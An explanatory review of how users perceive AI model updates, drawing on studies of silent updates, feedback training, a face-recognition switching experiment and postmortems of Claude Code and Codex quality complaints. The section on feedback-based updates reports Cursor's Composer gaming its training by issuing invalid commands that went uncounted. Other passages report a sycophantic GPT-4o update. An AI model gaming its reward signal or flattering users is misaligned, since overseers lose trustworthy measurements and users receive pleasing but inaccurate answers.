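# How well users judge whether an updated AI system has improved

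## What has to be judged when an AI system is updated

Companies often change the AI systems that people use every day, such as chatbots and coding assistants. They may replace the underlying model, train it further or rewrite the instructions it is given, and some companies do one of these things every few weeks. An update is any such change that alters how the system behaves. Companies generally intend updates to be improvements, and often they are, but an update can also make a system worse, or better at one task and worse at another.

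Users have to judge for themselves whether an update has improved the system. Their judgment affects which tasks they hand over, how closely they check the results, and whether they go back to an older version if the company still offers one. It also affects later versions, because companies train them on users' reactions.

### Kinds of update, and what a user sees

Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The rest of the software is called the harness. It includes the system prompt (instructions the company places before every conversation), memory handling, and default settings such as how long the model works on a question before answering. An update can change the weights, the harness or both.

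- A new model can take the place of the old one. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations carried on automatically with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.
- Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples or ratings. The product's name need not change.
- A feedback-based update draws on corrections or ratings from users, either as training material or as a way of choosing between candidate versions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe an extreme case at the coding company Cursor, which turns users' reactions into new weights for its Composer model as often as every five hours.
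- A harness change leaves the weights alone. On January 22, 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through its system prompt.

These changes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Users sometimes get a notice, but it is usually vague. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced a February 2026 update with the words "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). Sometimes even the company doesn't notice a change. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time on two ChatGPT settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It accidentally shortened a third setting too, Extended, which is meant for questions where depth and accuracy matter more. OpenAI restored Extended on February 4, so for most of a month, people who had deliberately chosen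 that setting got less thinking time than they had asked for.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users get but is not publicly disclosed. They reviewed the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version of the model it used. Only two of the nine published a list that matches general model names to dated versions. One such general name, deepseek-chat, stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

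Because companies disclose updates poorly, it is unclear how often anything changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which other software can reach a model) every hour for more than four months, and checked for shifts in the probabilities of the first piece of the reply. Most endpoints looked stable, but the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among the 19 that OpenAI ran. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. None of the companies they asked confirmed a change, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

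### Why an update trained on feedback can fail

An update based on user feedback can leave a system no better or even worse, although users themselves have pointed out what was wrong. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives three reasons this can happen: users' preferences conflict, the training signal misrepresents what users want, or there is too little of that signal.

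One model usually serves many people, whose preferences can conflict. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates 60 raters. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a model on people's ratings.) Twenty raters prefer answers of 20 to 35 words, twenty prefer 60 to 90 words, and twenty prefer technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. A compromise between the first two groups would be roughly 50 words, which is too long for the first and too short for the second. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much satisfaction is lost when training treats all the ratings as if they came from one "mythical user", as standard methods do. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average satisfaction that any version of the model could have given the real users, divided by the average satisfaction that the trained version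 gives them. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that average satisfaction is half of what was possible.

Misread feedback is a harder problem to notice. Asking for ratings interrupts people, so developers also infer feedback from what users type next. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find replies in real chat logs that had dissatisfied users and to rewrite them based on the users' complaints. They then fine-tuned a small model, Vicuna-7B, on the rewritten replies. Its score on WildBench, a set of long and difficult real requests, fell from 26.0 to 23.38, though it did better on a set of short questions. Fine-tuning on versions rewritten without the complaints raised the WildBench score, which suggests that the complaints caused the drop. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to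 guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They also found praise no more reliable, as they noticed users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Users can also be sincerely wrong about what they received. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models work by day as customer-service agents for simulated customers, then trained them each night on the conversations that seemed successful from the customers' parting words. The customers could not see the company's database, so they often thanked the models for a cancellation or a payment that had gone wrong. Such failures made up 80% of the conversations that the models learned from, and the share of test tasks that the larger model completed fell from 23% to 4%. Misplaced thanks did not cause all of that fall, since training on the true outcomes also lowered the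 score, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance.

A model in training can also learn to exploit a mistake in how its output is judged. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's training software at first discarded every example in which the model, Composer, issued an invalid command. Composer then began to issue more invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. Cursor corrected the rule. It also tests each candidate version before release, because a version trained on users' reactions may still be worse in unexpected ways.

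To address the problem of too little data, Kongsilp ran a second set of trials in a simulated online shop, using a stricter reader that accepted only clear verdicts from shoppers. This kept nearly all the failures out of the training material but left only about two lessons a day. Four of five models did well for two weeks and then declined, and by day 60 they were no better than models that had graded their own work. Kongsilp does not identify the cause, since some models in earlier trials had held their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. In any case, a single user's few corrections are little to work from, because they do not determine how the rest of the system's behaviour should change.

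### What counts as an improvement

An improvement is a higher expected value, by the user's own standards, over the cases the user will meet. In symbols, the value of a version *s* is

V(s) = Σ p(x) · u(s, x)

where the sum runs over all kinds of case *x*, *p(x)* is the share of the user's future work that each kind makes up, and *u(s, x)* is how good the version's output is on that kind of case, judged by what the user actually wants. The update is an improvement if V(new) is greater than V(old). Solomon and colleagues use the same idea for systems that act over many steps, where the value is the total reward that the system can expect to collect under the user's preferences.

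"What the user actually wants" can differ from what pleases them on first reading. If a user wants correct answers, a fluent wrong answer has a low *u* even if the user liked it.

In a hypothetical case, a shop owner uses an assistant to draft replies to customers and marks each draft out of ten. The shop receives ten kinds of email equally often. The replies to refund requests are far too long, so the owner corrects one, and an update then makes replies shorter.

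| Kind of email | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refund request (the one corrected) | 4 | 9 |
| Delivery date | 7 | 8 |
| Opening hours | 7 | 8 |
| Change of address | 8 | 8 |
| Copy of an invoice | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong item sent | 7 | 6 |
| Damaged goods | 8 | 5 |
| Warranty question | 8 | 5 |
| Technical fault | 7 | 4 |
| Complaint about staff | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 7.1 | 6.5 |

If the owner rechecks the refund request, as most people probably would, the update looks like a big improvement. Across all ten kinds of email, it is a regression, meaning that it made the system worse at something it did before, because short replies suit simple questions but fail customers who need an explanation. The verdict also depends on how much of each kind of email a shop receives, so two shops could disagree about the same update and both be right. If refund requests made up more than about a fifth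 of the owner's email, with the rest spread evenly, the new version would be better overall.

The effect was milder in the gridworld experiment by Solomon and colleagues. Among participants who saw no demonstration, updates raised the score on the board just corrected in 74% of comparisons, but raised the average score across boards in 65%. Commercial-style releases can also get worse on some questions even when they are clearly better overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study these "negative flips", questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older of two Qwen versions gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but the newer one answered "howler monkey". In five pairs of successive models, the older model solved 43 to 125 problems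 in a standard programming set, and the newer one failed 10 to 17 of those. A user whose work resembles the flipped cases will find the new version worse, even though its average score is higher.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Is the new version better?" can stand for at least four questions, and studies of users often run them together:

- Did it change?
- Do I prefer it?
- Is it more often right?
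- Should I rely on it more?

Detecting a change, measuring preference and judging accuracy require different kinds of evidence. Hourly monitoring like that of Chauvin and colleagues can reveal a change but not whether it was good. Users can report their preferences directly, but accuracy has to be checked against a standard outside the user, such as a known answer, a program that runs or a bill that adds up.

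The answers to these questions can also conflict. When OpenAI shortened its thinking times, users did prefer the speed, but their preference didn't show whether the faster answers were correct as often. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the responses had become too agreeable. Such sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can raise preference while lowering accuracy. Even careful measurements tend to mix the questions. Jackson and colleagues compared Composer versions on live users and reported that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and that responses came 10.3% sooner. Edits that stay in place are probably more useful, though some may contain undiscovered bugs.

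Whether someone should rely on an updated system depends on their own accuracy as well as the system's. Suppose an update raises a system's accuracy on some kind of question from 60% to 70%, and users can't tell which answers are wrong. A bookkeeper who gets 80% right unaided should still use their own answers, while a trainee who gets 65% right should switch from their own answers to the system's. Both would be correct to call the update an improvement, but only the trainee has reason to act differently.

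### How to score a user's judgment

Terms from detection research can be used to measure how well people answer such questions. When a user says "it changed", the answer is a hit if the system did change and a false alarm if it did not. The same terms apply to the judgment "it improved". Automatic monitoring can also raise false alarms and miss changes, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to keep both errors low. A response bias is a tendency to give one answer, such as "it improved", whatever the evidence.

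Users can score well even when their judgments are biased. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 updates improve a system and 20 make it worse.

| User | Hits (of 80 good updates) | False alarms (of 20 bad updates) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "improved" | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Tries each update on some real work | 64 | 4 | 80 |

Both users are right 80 times, but the one who always says "improved" accepts all 20 bad updates. If the company has a poor year and only 40 of 100 updates are good, that user's score drops to 40, while the user who tests still scores 80 with the same rates of hits and false alarms. A study therefore has to report hits and false alarms separately, because the percentage of correct verdicts alone doesn't show whether users can tell good updates from bad ones or simply assume that updates help. When a company's updates usually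 help and the user has no other evidence, "improved" is the best guess. That guess becomes a problem when a bad update does real damage, or when evidence was available and the user did not look at it.

For reliance, the corresponding idea is trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in a system follows its actual reliability. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. A single update can produce both. Suppose a system was right about 70% of invoices and 70% of contracts, and after an update it is right about 90% of invoices and 50% of contracts. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is still 70%. A user who notices the better invoices and starts accepting everything will over-rely on the system for contracts, while a colleague who stops using it after one bad contract will under-rely on it for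 invoices.

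## Noticing that the system has changed

Users are poor at noticing an update that nobody has announced. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) seem to have tested this most directly in *What Lies Beneath?*, using face-recognition software that helps people identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. Searching for faces is a narrower task than talking to a chatbot, but it has known right answers, so the researchers could check how well people did the task as well as what they noticed.

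### An unannounced switch between two models

In the first of two studies, 252 people did eight searches each. In each search, the software returned a ranked list of faces similar to a portrait, and the participant looked through the list for other photos of the same person. The software used one of two Microsoft models at random, one from 2017 or one from 2021, and the page did not show which. After each search, participants rated the model's accuracy on a scale from -100 to 100. From the second search on, they also judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search, which gave 1,764 judgments.

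The two models differed a great deal. On average, the old one returned 378 faces per photo and the new one returned 20. In the researchers' own benchmark, the new model retrieved 76% of the true matches, against 54% for the old one, and ranked them higher.

Participants were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin.

| | Said "different" | Said "same" |
|---|---|---|
| The model had switched | 56.98% | 43.02% |
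| The model had not switched | 61.62% | 38.38% |

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at identifying a change than at noticing that nothing had changed, since 56.98% is well above 38.38%. But people who can't detect anything, and who simply like to answer "different", would produce the same pattern. Signal-detection analysis separates the two. The researchers do not carry it out, but their figures are enough for it:

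1. The hit rate, H, is 0.57, from the first row of the table.
2. The false alarm rate, F, is 0.62, from the second row.
3. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, on which 0.5 becomes zero. Here z(H) is about 0.18 and z(F) about 0.30.
4. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) - z(F), which comes to about -0.12. Zero means no ability to tell a switch from no switch. A person with 69% hits and 31% false alarms would have a d′ of about 1.
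5. Response bias, written c, is -½ × (z(H) + z(F)), or about -0.24. A negative value means a leaning towards "different".

People said "different" slightly more often when the model had stayed the same. The gap is small enough that chance could explain it, particularly as each person gave seven answers, so it is safest to treat their sensitivity as zero. Pooling everyone's answers could still hide a few people who were good at noticing a change. The group's leaning toward one answer is clearer. The published percentages imply that the model had switched in about 56% of the comparisons, so always answering "different" would have scored about 56%, better than the group did.

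### Why people missed the switch

The likely cause is that the photo usually changed between searches. Some portraits are easy to match and others are hopeless with either model. In the benchmark, the two models had the same ranking score on nine of the 20 photos. Both scored perfectly on five of these, and neither returned a true match on the other four. Someone who went from a hopeless photo to an easy one would have seen a large improvement even if the model was the same, while someone who went from one easy photo to another might have seen no difference even if the model had switched. After an actual switch, one participant wrote, "Same AI? They got the two same matches".

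A chatbot user is in much the same position. They rarely ask the same question twice, so a worse answer may only mean that the question was harder.

The experiment could have partly tested this explanation. Each participant ran eight searches on seven photos, so one photo appeared twice, once with each model. If differences between photos hid the switch, participants should have done better when they could compare two searches on the same face. Mohanty and colleagues don't report a separate result for the repeated photo, so the explanation remains plausible but untested. The test would have been imperfect anyway, because participants compared each search only with the one just before it, and the two searches on the repeated photo weren't necessarily consecutive.

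Different photos cannot fully explain participants' difficulty, because the page also showed a useful cue. Participants saw how many faces each search had returned, next to the figure for the previous search. On the benchmark photos, guessing "old model" for more than 20 results and "new model" otherwise identifies the model correctly in 35 of 40 cases. A person who applied this rule to both searches would have correctly judged whether the model had changed about 78% of the time. The rule relies on hindsight, since participants had not been told how many results were typical of either model. Even so, the number of results had no significant effect on whether people thought the model had changed.

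The researchers also varied how long searches took, but this made no significant difference to people's answers across the experiment. They divided participants into four groups. The old model was faster in one group, the new model was faster in another, the delay was random in a third, and both models took equally long in the fourth. A slow search took 12 seconds and a normal one took three to five. Participants in the first two groups could have detected every switch between models from the delay alone.

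People judged whether the model had changed by how accurate it had seemed. The further apart their two accuracy ratings were, the more likely they were to report a change. (Mohanty and colleagues describe the direction of this effect inconsistently, but this is the direction they give with their results.) Perceived accuracy is a sensible cue because users care about accuracy, but over two searches it depends far too much on the photos.

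Earlier research suggests that people can notice changes more easily when they have more information. Mohanty and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wang and Yin in which people noticed updates to a model that explained its decisions, because the explanations changed. Longer experience might also help. The participants were new to the software and did only eight searches, whereas a daily chatbot user has months of experience to compare with.

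### How the same people could still rate the better model higher

Participants could not tell when the model had switched, but on average they rated the new model 33.62 and the old one 18.32, a highly significant difference.

These two results are compatible because they involve very different amounts of evidence. The reported test statistic implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points, which is large next to a gap of 15. If you picked one rating of each model at random, the new model's would be higher only about 58% of the time. But each average rests on about 1,000 ratings, so most of the variation between photos and between people cancels out, and a 15-point gap is easy to see.

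The same numbers show that a person could learn little from two searches. Suppose the ratings followed a bell curve and a participant said "different" whenever their last two ratings were more than about 42 points apart. They would say "different" in 60% of the cases where the model was the same and in about 61% of the cases where it had switched. A company that pools thousands of ratings could therefore measure an improvement that hardly any of its users would notice.

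The ratings also reflected how many matches participants believed they had found. Each face that a participant judged to be the same person in a different view raised the rating by about 24 points, and each face judged to be a different person lowered it by about 7. Participants did not know which of their matches were true, so a convincing false match would presumably have raised the rating as much as a true one. When a list contained no true match, their false positive rate was about a quarter with either model. In this experiment, the more accurate model led people to declare more matches and so received higher ratings, but an update that only produced more lookalikes might have done the same.

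### Whether users did better without noticing

Participants' recall, the share of the true matches in the list that they identified, rose from 56.05% to 62.64% with the new model. Their precision, the share of their declared matches that were true, barely changed (80.59% and 81.10%).

In their summary, Mohanty and colleagues call this "no measurable improvement in performance", and elsewhere they call it marginal. The first description is too strong, because recall rose by 6.6 points and the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0028), although the researchers did not correct for running several tests.

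The recall figure probably also understates what users gained, because it counts only the matches that the model had put in the list, and the new model put more of them there. Multiplying the share of true matches that each model retrieved by the share of those that participants identified gives the share of all true matches that participants found, which is roughly 30% for the old model and 48% for the new one. This is a rough estimate, because it combines averages from the benchmark and the experiment, but it suggests that people benefited a good deal from an update they could not detect.

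With the new model, people also spent 16.7 seconds less per search and scrolled past 11.6 fewer results, no doubt partly because there were fewer results to scroll past. Believing that the model had switched had almost no effect on how people searched, except that those who believed it scrolled through about two more results.

Better models don't always help their users this much. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied programmers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 because of a US export control directive. Most of them switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Having the stronger model raised the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (uncertainty range -1.4 to 4.3). The programmers knew they had changed models, so failing to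 notice the switch can't explain the small effect.

### What users believe about versions

In their second study, Mohanty and colleagues told people about the update and let them compare the two models. Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying Civil War portraits, had used the old model for years. In April 2023 it added the new one, with a button for switching between the two sets of results. Ten regular users each investigated ten photos of their own choice over two weeks and kept a diary. They knew which model was "old" and which was "new", but the researchers told them nothing else about the difference.

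Seven of the ten participants preferred the new model overall. Across the 100 photos, participants chose the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Some of that preference may come from the label "new", since people may expect a new model to be better. Mohanty and colleagues suggest testing this by presenting a worse model as the new one.

The reasons people gave often had more to do with how they liked to work than with accuracy. One user found the old model's 574 results overwhelming, compared with 17 from the new one. Another liked long lists because a match could appear far down the page. Judgments of accuracy also conflicted. One participant saw the new model miss a face that the old model had ranked second, while another saw the new model rank a known man first when the old model had not returned him. Both reports were probably accurate. The new model was better on average,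 but a user who investigates ten photos may well come across some on which the old model did better.

From experiences like these, participants built theories about how the models worked. Researchers call these folk theories, meaning informal explanations that people put together from their own use of a system. The participants' theories did not agree:

- One user thought the old model considered a wide range of features, from beards to chins. Others thought the new model was the one that matched eyes, ears and mouths well.
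- Two thought the old model paid special attention to headgear, such as soldiers' caps.
- One became convinced that the new model also picked up words tagged on the photos.
- Two found the old model slower, although both models took equally long. One of them explained that it was slower because it "produced far more results".

Some users in the diary study perceived a delay that did not exist, whereas in the experiment a real delay of up to 12 seconds had no significant effect on whether people thought the model had changed. The diary users had probably noticed the extra time they took to read a long list and blamed the model for it. Ten people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but these experienced users disagreed about what had changed even with both versions in front of them.

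Chatbot users have even less information, because many updates come without a label. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romantic relationships with chatbots, reports that people often attribute shorter or shallower replies to a model update or stricter censorship. Some of them may have been right, but the posts can't confirm it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that users may also mistake behaviour that comes from the hidden system prompt for a fixed trait of the model. The company can rewrite this prompt at any time, and the paper documents several edits in one week to the prompt behind xAI's Ask Grok feature.

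### Swapped answers and silently changed chatbots

There seems to be no published experiment that replaces one language model with another during ordinary use and counts both hits and false alarms, though some recent studies come close.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the answer a person had chosen instead of the model. Fifty people picked the better reply from each of several pairs of chatbot replies and explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. People failed to detect 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. Many justified a choice they hadn't made. One participant had picked a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

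Some participants may have noticed swaps without saying so. Wu found that 40% showed some form of awareness, and nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards although they had not objected to any swap at the time. Participants also may not have cared much which reply they had picked, because the replies were unfamiliar text on topics they had no stake in. But they had read the original reply only moments earlier, while someone who wonders whether a chatbot has got worse since last month must rely on a much older memory.

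People are unlikely to recognise how a version behaves if they have never seen the alternative. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), some participants discussed their opinions with a standard chatbot and others with a personalised one, without knowing which they had. Afterwards, the two groups rated the chatbot's sycophancy almost equally on a nine-point scale, with averages of 4.6 for the standard version and 4.4 for the personalised one. Participants sensed that the chatbot's opinions had moved closer to their own, but they greatly underestimated the shift.

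Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, shows what silent changes look like from a user's chair. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot set-ups to score the same 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms, using the ordinary chat pages. The answers revealed three changes in the services:

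- Mistral's chatbot began to write comments three to four times as long, and its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. On the page, a private mode got a new name, and a day later the option for longer thinking disappeared.
- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training knowledge. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it gave a neutral score to about twice as many actions. A user could have found out only by asking the model about itself.
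- On five days, Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores than usual, with no sign of a change on the page, in its stated knowledge date or in the length of its comments.

Vasilyev did not test whether people notice such changes. An attentive user might well have noticed Mistral's longer comments, but the change in Opus 5 would have been very hard to see without a record of many answers to the same questions. Chatbots' answers also vary when the system has not changed. When Vasilyev gave the same chatbot an identical list of actions twice, the two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, on a scale from -5 to 5. A different answer to one repeated question is therefore weak evidence of a change, even though repeating the question avoids the differences between cases that probably misled people in the face-search experiment. Distinguishing a change from ordinary variation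 requires repeated questions and a statistical check.

People's standards can also rise, which makes an unchanged system seem worse. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. That share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The same voters became harsher over time, and the rise remained when the researchers allowed for the kinds of question people asked. But throughout 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model's answer as often as before.

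## What users' complaints reveal about a change

A single user can rarely tell whether a system has changed. Thousands of users who share their experiences online might do better, since some of the luck in those experiences cancels out. Public complaints that a model "got worse" can therefore serve as a detector of bad updates. A surge of complaints is a hit if the system has really become worse, and a false alarm if it hasn't.

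### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented case of users correctly noticing a decline comes from spring 2026. For weeks, users of Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that its work had got worse. In a postmortem published on April 23, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the programming interface that other companies' software uses to reach the same models.

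| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | People using any of these models |

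Claude Code's effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, even though most could have changed it in seconds. Some were probably content with medium, and others may never have connected the setting with the poor work they were getting. After more complaints, the company reversed the change.

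The second change was meant to save time and money by clearing the model's old reasoning once when someone returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Users said the assistant was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Others complained that their usage allowances were running out too fast. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because each clearing forced the system to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused.

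Whether people encountered this bug depended on their working habits. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, the software developer Willison (2026) counted 11 such idle sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A programmer who finished every task in one sitting would never have seen it.

The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, the company ran broader tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both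 Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit.

Few people could probably have noticed a drop of that size in their own work. The drop may have been larger on some tasks than on the test, but if it was about three extra failures per hundred tasks, a user would have needed hundreds of tasks to be sure of it. Some of the users who complained between April 16 and April 20 may have been reacting to the new model itself.

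### What users got right and wrong

Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, and they said so before Anthropic could confirm it. The company began investigating reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its employees' use nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), employees were using different builds from the public one. Even tests on public builds could miss the reasoning bug, because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

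The complaints were inconsistent. The three changes reached different people on different dates, so one user's assistant was forgetful, another's was slightly less careful, and a third's was fine. To Anthropic, this looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, but many unrelated chance failures would look the same.

Users did worse at explaining the decline. According to Anthropic, the model's weights had not changed, so theories that the company had weakened the model itself were wrong. Users who suspected only that they were getting less computing effort than before were right if they had kept the new default. Anthropic's motives are harder to establish. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic cleared old reasoning to cut its own costs and used speed as an excuse. Anthropic said it wanted to make resumed sessions faster and cheaper for users, but the same change could also have cut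 its own costs.

Some complaints included detailed evidence. Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, covering 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that it reasoned less. The postmortem does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms closely match the three causes. Anthropic credited the users who sent reports through a feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

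Users' reports that a fix worked need the same scrutiny. After Anthropic announced that it had removed the length limit, a Reddit user reported that the instruction was still there and built a workaround. InfoQ takes the improvement this user then reported as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the user expected their own workaround to help.

### How a small fault becomes a surge

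*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar episode at Anthropic the year before, when three bugs in the systems that run its models made some answers worse between August and early September 2025. The timing roughly indicates how large a fault must be before complaints stand out.

The first bug began on August 5. It sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. Some users complained in early August, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Negative reports spiked the day of the change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two.

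Users complained very little when one request in 125 went to the wrong kind of server, and much more when the share was climbing towards one in six. The other two bugs, which appeared on August 25 and 26, probably added to the spike in complaints. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and once that happened, their next messages were likely to be misrouted too. Some users therefore had repeated problems while their colleagues saw nothing wrong.

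Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that checks only the final answer records a success, even though a user watching the work would have seen the mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly when users hadn't submitted them as feedback.

One of the later bugs produced symptoms that a user's mood could not explain, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. The other sometimes caused the system to fail to consider the most probable next word. Whether this happened depended on what else the hardware was doing, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

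Anthropic reported in a notice at the time that Opus 4.1's quality was degraded for 56.5 hours, from the evening of August 25 to the early hours of August 28. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the notice worth recording because users' complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

### When nobody finds a cause

A complaint may be correct even if no change has been confirmed, because the search for one may have been too narrow or may not have finished. Showing that no change happened takes much better evidence than reporting that none was found.

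On September 9, 2025, Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) listed two faults that the company had fixed, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. On September 12 it added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3, which Anthropic had realized after noticing user reports that matched the bug. Someone who complained about Opus 3 on September 10 would probably have been right, even though the page did not yet list a fault in that model. Engineers could not reproduce the second fault in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change anyway.

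OpenAI's investigation of its own coding assistant, Codex, ended somewhere in between. Complaints had grown after the company launched a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, 2025. Neither employees' experience nor the main product statistics showed a decline, but OpenAI gave a team of engineers a week to do nothing but propose possible causes and check them. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that they had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They did find several smaller problems:

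- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it.
- When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary and carries on. Tests confirmed that results get worse with each summary, and a growing share of sessions used them.
- A bug sometimes made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

OpenAI's investigation did not confirm some suspicions. Users had reported that tasks took much longer, but OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall. In a few of the conversations users submitted, the model kept retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which may explain the reports. The engineers also tested two months of prompt changes and found that none had caused a regression. Because the team searched thoroughly and widely, this is fairly good evidence against a large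 general decline, though it doesn't show that users imagined the problems they reported.

Companies may also confirm a problem without giving details. In May 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex and the "Tibo" of the earlier report, announced that OpenAI had fixed two issues that "could explain" about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5. According to *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026), OpenAI did not say what the issues were. The same article describes complaints about Opus 4.7 that continued after Anthropic's April repairs, though its examples are two posts with fewer than 2,000 views each. Complaints that outlast a repair could mean that a fault remains, or only that people's opinions are slow to recover.

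#### The GPT-4 dispute of 2023

People were arguing over whether models secretly get worse before any of these products existed. In July 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was deteriorating. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI executive, denied it and wrote that "we make each new version smarter than the previous one". He hypothesized that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed. He denied that the model had got worse but not that it had changed, since he referred to successive versions.

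Days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. One test asked whether a given number was prime. *Here's why people think GPT-4 might be getting dumber over time* recounts that the June version wrongly answered no for 17,077 and gave no reasoning. Accuracy on the whole set fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that the complaints had been right.

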